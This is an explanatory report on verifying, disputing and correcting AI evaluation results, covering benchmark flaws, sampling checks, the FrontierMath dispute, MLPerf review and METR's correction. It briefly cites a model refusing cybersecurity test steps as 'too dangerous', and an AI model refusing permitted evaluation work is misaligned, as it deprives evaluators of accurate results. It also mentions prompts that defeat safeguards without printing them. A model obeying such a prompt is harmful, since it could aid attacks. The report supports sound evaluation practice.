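For the first edition in 2023, the researchers collected public information about ten developers and sent each one its draft scores. Developers could object to a score and point to evidence, and the researchers decided whether to change the score before publication. In 2024, the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports, then scored the reports and discussed the scores with the developers. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Much of the increase came from information that developers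 newly disclosed during the process, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per developer.

This kind of correction is unusual because a developer that got a zero for not disclosing the energy used in training could gain the point by publishing the figure, even though the zero had been correct. This serves the index's purpose, since readers get the information, but the published average then partly measures how developers behave when they are about to be graded. Printing the draft scores beside the final ones would separate the researchers' errors from the companies' new disclosures.

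The December 2025 edition covered 13 developers and used revised indicators. The average score fell to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to the new indicators and the different set of companies, so it doesn't show that every developer became more secretive.

Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of that edition, shows how much a company can check. For each indicator, it lists the question, the score, the reason, the rule for awarding the point and an example of an answer that would earn it. One indicator asks how a developer pays the main sources of its licensed data. xAI scored zero because the researchers had no information about this. A developer earns the point by describing the payment structure or by stating that its contracts forbid it from doing so. xAI or anyone else could therefore show that the zero was wrong by pointing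 to an existing public statement of either kind.

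## What the named party may inspect

A score for how a system behaves is harder to check than a transparency score, because the evidence usually isn't public. Larkspur's developer had only six transcripts as evidence, whereas an English hospital facing an alarm gets all the relevant data.

### The evidence behind a percentage

A developer checking a result needs to know what the evaluator ran, what the system answered and how those answers became a score.

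| Evidence | An error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, settings and hosting company | The evaluator tested an old version, or a host ran a compressed copy |
| Full prompts, including background instructions and available tools | Two instructions conflicted, or the system lacked a tool it needed |
| Transcripts | The system found the answer online, or refused a task that it could have done |
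| Scoring rules, grading code and the grader's own logs | The grader counted a restated request as compliance |
| Runs and items left out, and settings tried and dropped | The evaluator reworded requests until the system failed |
| Repeat runs and margin of error | A gap between two systems disappears on a second run |

The AAIMES Network, a group of governments that includes Britain, Japan and the United States, recommends in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that evaluators keep nearly all of this anyway. It also warns that a model's answers can vary between runs even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. A developer that reruns one request and gets a different answer therefore hasn't proved that the evaluator made a mistake.

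Few published results come with this much detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, analysed about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these details and the developers gave none. Developers who ask evaluators for a full evidence package are asking for more than they usually publish themselves.

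Errors in tests can be large. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an AI agent handles a simulated customer's requests under an airline's written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that the more capable agents failed more often, and read the transcripts. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had expected answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

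The benchmark counts a task as passed only if the agent would succeed in all five repeated attempts. This is strict: an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten on every task would score only about 59%. Across 13 models, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the researchers removed the flawed tasks. If both averages are right, the models averaged only 1.6% on the flawed tasks. A low pass rate can't show whether a task is very hard or broken, but a transcript often can. However, a search that starts from failures will seldom find tasks that agents passed undeservedly.

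The named party can rarely read every transcript. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a set of evaluations can produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. At 30 pages each, 2,000 transcripts would total 60,000 pages, far more than a developer's staff could read in two weeks.

Software can do some of the searching. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, describe a cybersecurity test in which a model did unexpectedly badly. In some transcripts it declined steps as "too dangerous", so the researchers searched the rest for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search missed refusals that used other words. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading runs that ended suspiciously early, hit a length limit, or failed an easy task when the same system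 had solved harder ones.

### Why the developer can't simply have everything

If Larkspur's evaluator handed over all 100 requests and answers, the developer could check every grade. But it could also train Larkspur to refuse those 100 requests, and the next version would score almost perfectly without being any safer in general.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a wider version of this conflict. A *mutual privacy problem* exists when the model's owner and the evaluator each need something from the other that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the owner wants to keep to itself. The owner may need to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, but watching the evaluator work would reveal test items it wants to keep secret.

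Even the scoring rule can be worth hiding. A developer that knows the evaluator counts only how often Larkspur refuses harmful requests can raise Larkspur's score by making it refuse nearly everything. The evaluator can avoid this without hiding the rule by also counting how often Larkspur refuses harmless requests.

Test items are also less secret than they seem, because evaluators usually send them to a commercial model through the developer's own servers. Some developers offer not to keep customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify this. For this reason, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private puzzles back. The developer still has to find the test among its ordinary traffic, and its servers have no record of the grades. An evaluator can keep the solutions to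 a mathematics test secret, but Larkspur's test has no such solutions because the right response to each request is a refusal.

### How many transcripts to show

The most cautious evaluator would share only summary statistics, such as failure rates by topic and how often human graders agreed with the automated one. The developer couldn't train on these, but could use them to check the arithmetic and notice oddities such as a 40% failure rate on invoices and 3% on everything else. However, summary statistics wouldn't have shown that the grader was misreading restated requests.

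A developer that checks 59 randomly chosen items from a large test and finds no scoring mistakes has good evidence that fewer than 5% of the items are mis-scored. If 5% were mis-scored, the chance of all 59 being correctly scored would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. For equally strong evidence that the error rate is below 1%, the developer would have to check 299 items. The number of items needed is roughly three divided by the error rate.

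A clean sample doesn't show that there are no errors. If two systems are two points apart, an error rate of 4% could reverse their order, so the evaluator should choose the sample size based on the smallest difference it plans to report. The calculation also assumes that the developer recognises every error it sees. If it recognises only four in five, it has about a 9% chance of missing a 5% error rate with 59 items, and needs 74 items to bring that chance back below 5%.

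Checking a small test takes a smaller sample but uses up a larger share of its items. Larkspur's grader misgraded five of 100 answers. A random sample of 45 would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all five, but it would have used up nearly half the test.

If the evaluator had drawn the developer's six transcripts at random from the 17 failures, the chance of including at least one misgraded answer would have been about 93%. If it had drawn them from all 100 transcripts, the chance would have been about 27%. Sampling failures is therefore an efficient way to find answers wrongly marked as failures, but it can't reveal harmful answers that the grader mistook for refusals. Someone other than the developer has to check a separate sample of the passes to find those errors.

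The evaluator also has to show that it didn't keep redrawing until it got a clean sample. It can do this by first publishing a digital fingerprint of the numbered transcripts, so that it can't swap them later, and then using a public lottery result to choose the numbers. If the sample contains even one error, the evaluator should look for the cause and recheck every item that cause could have affected. Correcting only the errors that developers find would favour those who look hardest.

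### Reading without taking a copy

A secure room lets the developer read all the material without taking any of it away, much like GAO's supervised readings of drafts that might leak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists document rooms, escorts and temporary accounts among the safeguards used in other industries, and proposes them for evaluators who read a developer's secrets. The same approach could work when a developer reads an evaluator's material. Larkspur's developer, for example, could send an engineer to the evaluator's office to read all 100 transcripts and leave a list of suspected errors.

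This is the most complete check a developer could make itself, but it relies on the engineer's discretion. An engineer who remembers only that the test contained forged invoices and fake references could still have colleagues write 1,000 similar training examples. Sending someone who doesn't work on training would reduce that risk, but the evaluator would still have to trust the developer's account of what happened afterwards.

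Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' material and tells each only what it needs to know. A university could regrade Larkspur's 100 answers and report that five were wrong, without describing them. The developer would learn nothing it could train on, and the intermediary would be as likely to find errors in the developer's favour as against it.

An intermediary may not know the product well enough to notice a wrong setting. The developer can help by sending questions in advance, such as whether the grader treats a restated request as compliance. Both sides must also trust the intermediary, and Bucknall and colleagues expect some developers to resist giving up control.

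### After the developer has seen an item

The evaluator can retire the items it discloses and write new ones. Even if the developer trains on the old items, the next version of its system will be tested on questions it hasn't seen. But the new items may be easier or harder, so old and new scores can't be compared directly. The evaluator can measure the difference by running an older system on both sets, if it still has access to one. Replacing items can also be expensive, especially when experts write them. Job adverts quoted in an online discussion of one mathematics benchmark offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, so replacing 59 problems would cost about $18,000 to $59,000.

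A contract can forbid the developer to keep the test items or train on them. This gives the evaluator a legal claim if it discovers a breach, but doesn't help it discover one. A ban on "training" also might not cover writing similar questions, or using the items to choose between experimental versions of a model. ISED warns that developers can generate new training data from released test items, and concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the items substantially reduces the risk.

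Hidden markers can sometimes reveal a breach. A *canary string* is a long random code that the evaluator puts in every file of a test. If a model can later complete the code from its first half, its training data almost certainly included one of the files. If it can't, the evaluator has learned little, because the developer might have deleted the code or reworded the questions.

Comparing results on disclosed and undisclosed items is more informative, and ISED recommends holding some items back partly for this purpose. If the half shown to the developer was chosen at random, the two halves should be about equally hard. If the next version of Larkspur then failed one of 50 disclosed requests but ten of 50 undisclosed ones, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than one time in 100. Even if the developer had acted in good faith in fixing the failures it saw, the disclosed half would no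 longer show how Larkspur handles unfamiliar requests.

### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced FrontierMath, a set of difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its model o3 and claimed that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper. The four earlier versions had not mentioned this support, and the new one did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

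The January 2025 LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that its contract had barred it from revealing OpenAI's funding or access until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder.

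Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch AI was finalising that 50-problem set, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the commissioned problems and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. A rival such as Google could therefore be named in a FrontierMath result without being able to inspect the problems its model had failed, while OpenAI could inspect most of them.

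Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. People replying to him asked for a written agreement, and pointed out that a company could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental versions on them and keeping whichever did best. Chatbot Arena's private tests allowed the same kind of selection. None of this shows that OpenAI selected a model this way. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was genuine, but said that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until testing the model on the holdout set. That set was still in development, although Besiroglu had written as if it already existed.

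The holdout arrangement gives limited protection. With 50 problems, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The set could therefore expose a model that had memorised most of the other solutions, but not one whose developer had tuned it slightly. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems. But an evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there anyway, so withholding the solutions may be the most it can do.

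OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the benchmark's problems after the dispute, according to the benchmark's page, which Epoch AI updated after correcting errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. The page lists 338 problems, of which 12 are public.

### What a sealed computer can certify

Special hardware can run a test without revealing the developer's model to the evaluator or the evaluator's test to the developer. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype around a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted test items and grading code. The computer runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a signed certificate that ties the score to digital fingerprints of the model, the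 items and the code. In the full design, customers could later get proof that they were using the model that earned that score.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, compressed to fit. Processing 100,000 *tokens* (short pieces of text) cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, and took about 110 times as long. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. But models too large for a single chip would still need shrinking, so the certificate would describe a smaller model than the one people use.

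Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Running the test on several makers' machines would let each party rely on the certificate it trusts most, but a security flaw in any one of those machines could expose both the model and the test.

The certificate would have confirmed that Larkspur's faulty grader produced a failure rate of 17% from these 100 answers, but not that the rate was right. The developer would have had less to check than with ordinary summary statistics, because only one number leaves the machine. Someone has to inspect the grading code first, and in this design the evaluator and a regulator agree on the code and the items before the test. An independent reader would also have to check a sample of the grades, because a grader that is a language model can make mistakes that nobody would find by reading its code.

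*Zero-knowledge proofs* use mathematics instead of sealed hardware for a similar purpose. They prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs, but they are far slower still. Bucknall and colleagues found that the proposals they reviewed protected the developer's model but let the developer see the whole test.

### Transcripts that are dangerous or private

Some transcripts are unsafe to publish even if nobody could train on them, because they contain a patient's medical history or working instructions for a cyberattack. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. For example, the developer needs the exact prompt that defeats Larkspur's safeguards so that it can fix them. Danger to the public is therefore a weak reason to withhold a transcript from the developer. The case is stronger for withholding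 an expert's reference answers to a test about biological weapons, because few of the developer's staff need to see them. A vetted specialist could check the grades based on those answers for both sides.

Personal information is hard to remove from logs without destroying evidence. Dubois and colleagues list filtering it out as a step in preparing logs. But if a medical assistant recommends too high a dose for an 83-year-old woman, deleting her age may make the answer look reasonable. Removing her name and changing her age to 85 would protect her better than printing the original, and would leave the error visible. The evaluator should mark such changes and have someone who has seen the original confirm that they don't affect the grade.

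Outside readers can still learn much without the transcripts. ISED recommends describing how the evaluator created and validated the items, with background data and perhaps invented examples. Readers also need the scoring rule in general terms and the number of items in each topic, besides the version, settings and margin of error. The evaluator can report how many transcripts the developer inspected, who chose them, and how many errors it found. Kirgis and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators controlled access to the transcripts and keeping a public register of known flaws in each benchmark.

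An invented example may be easier than the real items, so the report should warn readers of this. If the Larkspur report printed a crude request for a forged invoice while the real test disguised such requests as bookkeeping exercises, readers would think Larkspur had failed a much easier test than the real one. Someone who has read the real items should confirm that the examples are typical, and the report should name that person or organisation.

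## How long review should last and who settles a dispute

A developer that receives evidence needs time to read it. Suppose an engineer takes ten minutes to check one of Larkspur's answers and its grade. Checking 59 answers, enough to reveal an error rate of 5%, would take about ten hours. Checking 299, enough to reveal a rate of 1%, would take about 50 hours, just over six working days. An AI agent's transcripts can run to dozens of pages, and at an hour each, even 59 would take one engineer more than seven working days. Most checks should therefore fit into one or two weeks, especially if several people share the reading. A developer may ask for much longer because it wants to fix the problems the test found before publication.

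### Checking a fact and repairing a flaw

Credit ratings have some of the shortest notice periods. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a company or government is to repay its debts. EU law originally gave the rated company at least 12 hours before publication to point out factual errors, and those hours could all fall overnight. Since 2013 the company has had a full working day. The period is probably so short because a rating can move the price of a company's bonds, and people who learned of it early could trade on it.

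Investors also use ESG ratings, which assess a company's environmental, social and governance record. The EU regulation on these ratings, published on EUR-Lex (2024), requires a provider to notify the company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating. The company can ask for the data behind the rating free of charge. The notification duty covers ratings issued from 2 July 2026, according to the European Securities and Markets Authority's answer *Application of two working day notification period* (2025).

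Two working days may not be enough for a company to use the data it requests. ESMA's *Scope of two working day notification period* (2026) explains that the period covers the notice and the company's request for data, but not the fact-checking. Once the period ends, the provider can issue the rating without waiting for comments. A company that finds a mistake later can complain, and staff who did not work on the rating must investigate. It can also complain that the provider misapplied its method or that the rating doesn't represent the company fairly. EU law therefore leaves most disputes until after publication, when they can no longer delay the rating.

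A commercial benchmark for AI has similar deadlines. Signal65's *Benchmark Governance* (2026), a testing firm's rules marked as a draft, gives vendors five working days to check results for hardware and platforms, where configuration details take time to verify. Vendors get one working day to check results for a new model, because readers want them while the release is current and the firm has already documented the test platform. One day is long enough to confirm a version number, but an engineer who spends ten minutes on each answer could check only 48 in eight hours.

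Repairs take longer than checks because a developer has to reproduce the fault, change the system, make sure the change hasn't broken anything else, and get the new version to customers. CERT/CC, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days under its 2025 policy. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that customers can install the fix. AI systems can take even longer to repair. After the *Gender Shades* warning, IBM had new results within 52 days, but Microsoft and Megvii released their updates after about six months.

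An evaluator can set separate deadlines for different parts of a report. Larkspur's evaluator could publish the failure rate as soon as the developer has checked the facts, but withhold the prompt that defeats Larkspur's safeguards for another 45 or 90 days while the developer works on a repair. If the whole report had to wait for the repair, the developer could keep an embarrassing failure rate secret for three months because of one dangerous prompt.

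### What review costs when models change every few weeks

Epoch AI (2026) found that the lead on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, changed hands after a median of about seven weeks. Suppose a developer releases the leading model on day 0 and a rival overtakes it on day 49. An evaluator without early access starts testing on day 0 and finishes a draft on day 14. That leaves at most 35 days for readers to see the results while the model still leads. The table shows how much of that time different procedures would use, counting five working days as a week.

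| Procedure | What the time is for | Length | Day of publication | Days of lead remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU credit rating | Pointing out factual errors | 1 working day | 15 | 34 |
| Signal65, new model | Pointing out factual errors | 1 working day | 15 | 34 |
| EU ESG rating | Requesting data and pointing out factual errors | 2 working days | 16 | 33 |
| Signal65, hardware | Checking configuration and facts | 5 working days | 21 | 28 |
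| US product safety (CPSC) | Commenting on accuracy and fairness | 15 days, or 20 if disputed | 29 or 34 | 20 or 15 |
| US state audit (GAO) | Commenting on a draft report | 7 to 30 days | 21 to 44 | 28 to 5 |
| CERT/CC | Repairing a flaw | 45 days | 59 | None |
| Project Zero | Repairing a flaw | 90 days | 104 | None |
| English clinical audit (HQIP) | Rechecking data and hearing the hospital | 65 working days | 105 | None |

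A result remains useful after a model loses the lead. A hospital that has bought the model still needs to know how it fails, and half of the leads last longer than the median. But the clinical timetable wouldn't help someone choosing between new models. The hospital gets only 25 of the timetable's 65 working days to reply, and the audit's own checks and decisions take most of the rest. An AI evaluator could save time by rechecking its own analysis while the tests are running.

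### Urgent danger, release decisions and joint dates

Some findings can't wait even a week. Project Zero cuts its 90 days to seven if attackers are already using a flaw, and the CPSC can shorten its notice when public health and safety require it. An AI evaluator needs a similar exception, but however serious the danger, it should apply only when readers can act on the warning before the developer fixes the problem. If an AI medical assistant sometimes recommends ten times the right dose of a blood thinner, hospitals can protect patients by no longer asking it about doses, so the evaluator should warn them the same day it tells the developer. If a short prompt makes a chatbot explain how to build a bomb, most readers can do nothing to protect themselves, and publishing the prompt would mainly help people who want to use it.

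When an evaluator tests a model before its release, a factual check can take time away from testing. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers demand very fast results from outside evaluators. Suppose an evaluator gets a model 15 working days before the company decides whether to release it. If the evaluator reserves ten of those days for a factual check, it has only five left for testing. It would do better to use nearly all 15 for testing and give the unchecked finding to the people making the decision, who can ask the company's engineers about possible mistakes. The formal check of the public report can come later, because the unchecked finding hasn't yet harmed the company's reputation. The contract should forbid the company from quoting that finding in its launch announcement, since it would probably quote only a good one.

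Evaluators who compare several developers often want to publish every result on the same date, so that no company gets a head start in the news. If any developer can postpone that date, a delay becomes more likely with each developer added. With five developers, each with an independent 10% chance of asking for more time, the chance of at least one postponement is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%. The evaluator can avoid this by fixing the date in advance and marking any result that a developer still disputes, rather than leaving it out, which would reward developers for objecting.

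### The 2025 proposal for reporting AI flaws

Disclosure deadlines work best when the person who finds a flaw knows whom to tell. In AI, that person often doesn't know, because the same flaw can affect many systems. The prompt that defeats Larkspur might also work on its rivals, or on other products built on the same model. Companies don't always reveal which model they use, so the evaluator may not know everyone who needs a warning.

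In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 authors. A researcher would fill out a standard report identifying the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. If the flaw concerns a system's answers, the researcher would also report how often the bad answers appear. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass the report to affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and later to the public. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay before public release and help handle requests to extend it.

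The centre could judge such a request more neutrally than the developer, which may prefer secrecy, or the researcher, who may want attention. But every additional company that receives a report makes a leak more likely, and the company slowest to make repairs has a reason to ask for the longest delay. Longpre and Appel don't give a standard number of days. A firm limit, such as CERT/CC's 45 days, would stop one slow company from keeping the other companies' customers uninformed.

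The centre would do little for a developer that thinks its score is wrong. Its job would be to pass reports of flaws to the people who can fix them, whereas settling a dispute over a score requires someone to judge the evidence.

### How competitors review MLPerf results

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests themselves and submit their results, which their competitors check before publication. Under a 2024 version of the rules, submissions close on a Friday afternoon, and the organisers circulate a summary half an hour later. Every submitter may inspect all the results and code, which are not yet public.

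Each company must review at least one other submission, and the organisers generally pair companies that submitted similar numbers of results. An objection has to name the company that makes it, the lines of code at issue and the rule they break. The main deadlines are:

- **Week 1:** competitors file objections by Friday.
- **Week 2:** the accused company answers on Monday, and a committee decides the easy cases on Tuesday and the rest on Thursday.
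- **Week 3:** the committee settles the scores on Tuesday, and companies hand in corrected code on Wednesday.
- **Week 4:** the results appear together on Wednesday, 26 days after submissions closed.

The committee consists of submitters' representatives and officials of MLCommons, the industry association that runs the benchmarks. It tries to reach a "grudging consensus", and if that fails, each submitting company has one vote, even on its own case. A chair who has not submitted anything can break a tie, and the last resort is a random number generator. Under the rules, competing interests are supposed to balance one another, since excluding everyone with a conflict would leave few people to vote.

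If the committee supports an objection, the company has to fix its submission. If the fix fails, the committee can ask the company to withdraw or to move its result to the "open" category, which gives companies more freedom to change the model. The committee can also excuse a mistake that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't alter the competitors' ranking.

A company that loses a dispute cannot appeal to a separate body before publication. After publication, any MLCommons member can challenge a result if correcting it would reduce the measured performance by more than 5%. At least four chairs screen the challenge. If they accept it, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a short report that includes the submitter's answer.

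Review by competitors has one great advantage over review by the named party, because a rival would have looked eagerly for harmful answers that Larkspur's grader had marked as refusals. But the rival might also have objected to answers that the grader had marked correctly. MLPerf limits this somewhat, because everyone who files an objection also has a submission under review, and votes are open. This could also tempt two companies to go easy on each other.

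An AI evaluator with secret test items couldn't show them to competitors. It could instead let one outside reviewer search for inflated scores and invite competitors to suggest what to look for.

MLPerf also lets companies withdraw some or all of their results in the third week, after they have seen their competitors' scores. Readers can't tell how many bad results companies have withdrawn, because the committee's deliberations are confidential.

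Review causes only part of the delay. With two rounds a year, a company whose system was ready at a random time would wait about three months on average for the next deadline, then 26 days for review. MLCommons (2026) announced that it would accept submissions at any time for MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark of AI services, because major models now arrive every few weeks. It promised to keep peer review and audits.

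According to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*, vendors should be able to include results in their product launches. If review still took 26 days, a vendor would have to submit almost four weeks before launch. Rolling submissions may also make competitors less careful to avoid unfair objections, since an objector may no longer have its own result under review at the same time. But ending the three-month wait speeds up publication far more than cutting a few days from the review would.

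### Arbitrators and expert panels

Most AI evaluators have no committee of competitors to settle disputes. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, recommends a formal way to escalate disagreements that ordinary review can't resolve, such as arbitration that doesn't significantly delay the audit. It doesn't specify who would arbitrate or how long they would have.

Kalkar and colleagues propose separate procedures for disputes over access and disputes over findings. If a company refused to hand over its monitoring logs, for example, it would have to offer an alternative. An arbitration authority would decide whether the alternative was good enough, and its decision would be final and legally binding. In a dispute over a finding, a panel of evaluators who had taken no part in the original work would give an opinion.

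The panel is modelled on British financial regulation, in which the Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent expert to review a firm at the firm's expense. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a central fund select and pay the panel, so that neither side could hire a sympathetic one.

Disputes over access and disputes over findings need different treatment. A decision on access has to be binding because an evaluator can't assess logs it never receives. If the company still refuses, the evaluator can report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A binding decision on a finding would be more troubling because it could force an evaluator to publish under its own name a conclusion it believes is wrong. A nonbinding opinion avoids this and still gives readers another expert's view.

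Neutral panellists would be hard to find. Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of the leading AI companies. A panellist might hope to work for the developer later, or might compete with the evaluator for contracts. Panellists would at least have to disclose such ties.

Speed is also a problem. If the evaluator in the timeline allowed one week for a factual check and the panel then took 30 days, it would finish on day 51, two days after the model lost its lead. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. The developer might also have changed the disputed model before the panel reported.

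### Three ways to end a deadlock

If the evaluator and the developer still disagree when the review period ends, the evaluator can publish its conclusion with the developer's objection beside it, a third party can settle the dispute before publication, or publication can wait until both sides agree.

Readers gain most in the short run if the evaluator decides, because they get the result on time and can weigh the objection. GAO does this with the agencies it audits. Signal65 also publishes over a vendor's objection, but its rules leave the vendor to make the objection public. If the evaluator is wrong, the developer could still lose customers, because many readers will remember the score and forget the objection.

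A good third party protects whichever side is right. But the hearing also benefits a developer whose bad result is accurate, because it delays publication even if the developer loses. A large company can afford a long hearing more easily than a small nonprofit.

Waiting for a developer to agree before publishing effectively gives it a veto. This mostly helps developers with bad results, who have no reason ever to agree. It would also protect a developer from a false accusation, but a third party could do that with much less delay.

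In an invented example of the trade-off, developers dispute 100 results, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A panel takes 30 days to review them and judges nine out of ten correctly.

- If the evaluators publish at once and nobody reviews the disputes, readers get the 80 right results on time, along with 20 wrong ones.
- If publication waits for the panel, only two wrong results get through. But 72 right ones appear a month late, and the panel wrongly rejects the other eight.
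- If publication waits for agreement, the developers can keep all 100 from appearing.

An evaluator can also publish at once, mark the result as disputed and add the panel's opinion a month later. Some readers would still believe one or more of the 20 wrong results until then. But the panel couldn't suppress the eight right results it misjudged, and readers could compare its reasons with the evaluator's. This is probably the best compromise for most disputed scores.

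Nobody can make a trade secret or a working cyberattack secret again after publication. If a developer says a passage would reveal one, a third party should decide whether the evaluator can publish that passage, and the evaluator should publish the rest of the report on time. If the third party misses its deadline, the evaluator can continue to withhold the passage and tell readers that the dispute is unresolved. The developer would keep its possible secret for longer, but it couldn't use the dispute to hold back the score.

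## Correcting and retracting a published result

Some wrong results will get through review, however long it lasts. The evaluator then has to correct a figure that buyers, journalists and rival companies may already have quoted. The right correction depends on how much of the result is still valid.

### Correction, warning, retraction and retirement

Academic journals have made this kind of decision for decades, and many follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). Under COPE's revised *Retraction guidelines* (2025), an editor should retract an article as soon as they are confident that it is seriously flawed or misleading. If the editor can't decide quickly, they should publish an *expression of concern*, which warns readers while the investigation continues. The investigation may end in a retraction, a correction or no action, according to Library Learning Space. According to JAMS's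 *Ethical Guidelines for Article Retractions*, a correction is enough if the main findings still hold and only a small part of the article is wrong.

COPE also recommends retracting articles that misrepresent their origins, for example through fictitious authors or undisclosed use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. An AI evaluation could deserve the same treatment even if its arithmetic is right. For example, readers couldn't rely on a result if the evaluator claimed to have reported every run but the developer had secretly chosen which runs to include.

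The owner of a test can retire it, a step with no close equivalent in journals. After a test has produced hundreds of results, its owner may learn that systems have trained on its items, or that most systems now score near the maximum. The owner can then stop using it for new systems without claiming that every old result was wrong.

| Action | When it fits | What happens to the old figure |
|---|---|---|
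| Correction | The evaluator knows what went wrong, and the main finding survives | It stays visible beside the new one |
| Warning | Someone has raised a credible doubt that the evaluator can't settle quickly | It stays, marked as in doubt |
| Retraction | Readers can no longer rely on the main finding, or the report misrepresents its basis | It stays readable, marked as withdrawn |
| Retirement of the test | The test no longer measures what people use it for | It stays as a historical record, with a note on the test's limits |

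Anyone with evidence should be able to ask for any of these. In journals the editor decides, and COPE advises editors not to wait for authors who won't cooperate. It also recommends that a retraction notice credit outsiders who raised the problem, if they agree and it is relevant. COPE set no deadline because cases differ too much. For an AI result, the evaluator decides, but it also produced the work in question, so it has more reason than an editor to hope the complaint is wrong.

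Larkspur's misgraded answers called for a correction. A warning would have been right between the second evaluator's report and the recheck of all 100 answers, because nobody yet knew whether five or 50 grades were wrong.

### METR's correction to its time horizons

METR publishes a *time horizon* for each model it tests. This is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR runs the model on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is an S-shaped curve, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

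Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also penalised large values of β, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. The penalty made each curve slightly too shallow, which moved the point where strong models' curves cross 50% towards longer tasks. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure at the time, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The penalty had also made weak models look slightly worse than they were, and had generally lowered the horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time.

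METR's note doesn't identify who found the mistake. On the results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added one line to the update log, dated 3 March, stating that it had "corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements". The line doesn't show which way the figures moved or how far. METR also posted about the correction on social media, and its *Progress Report* (2026) links to that post. The detailed note, which compares old and new values for every model, came out 17 days after the fix.

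The March correction also changed the results without changing their version number. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion from 170 tasks to 228 earlier that year, and the results page still offers the old series separately. But because the corrected results kept the same label, two people can accurately copy different horizons for the same model from METR and both call them Time Horizon 1.1.

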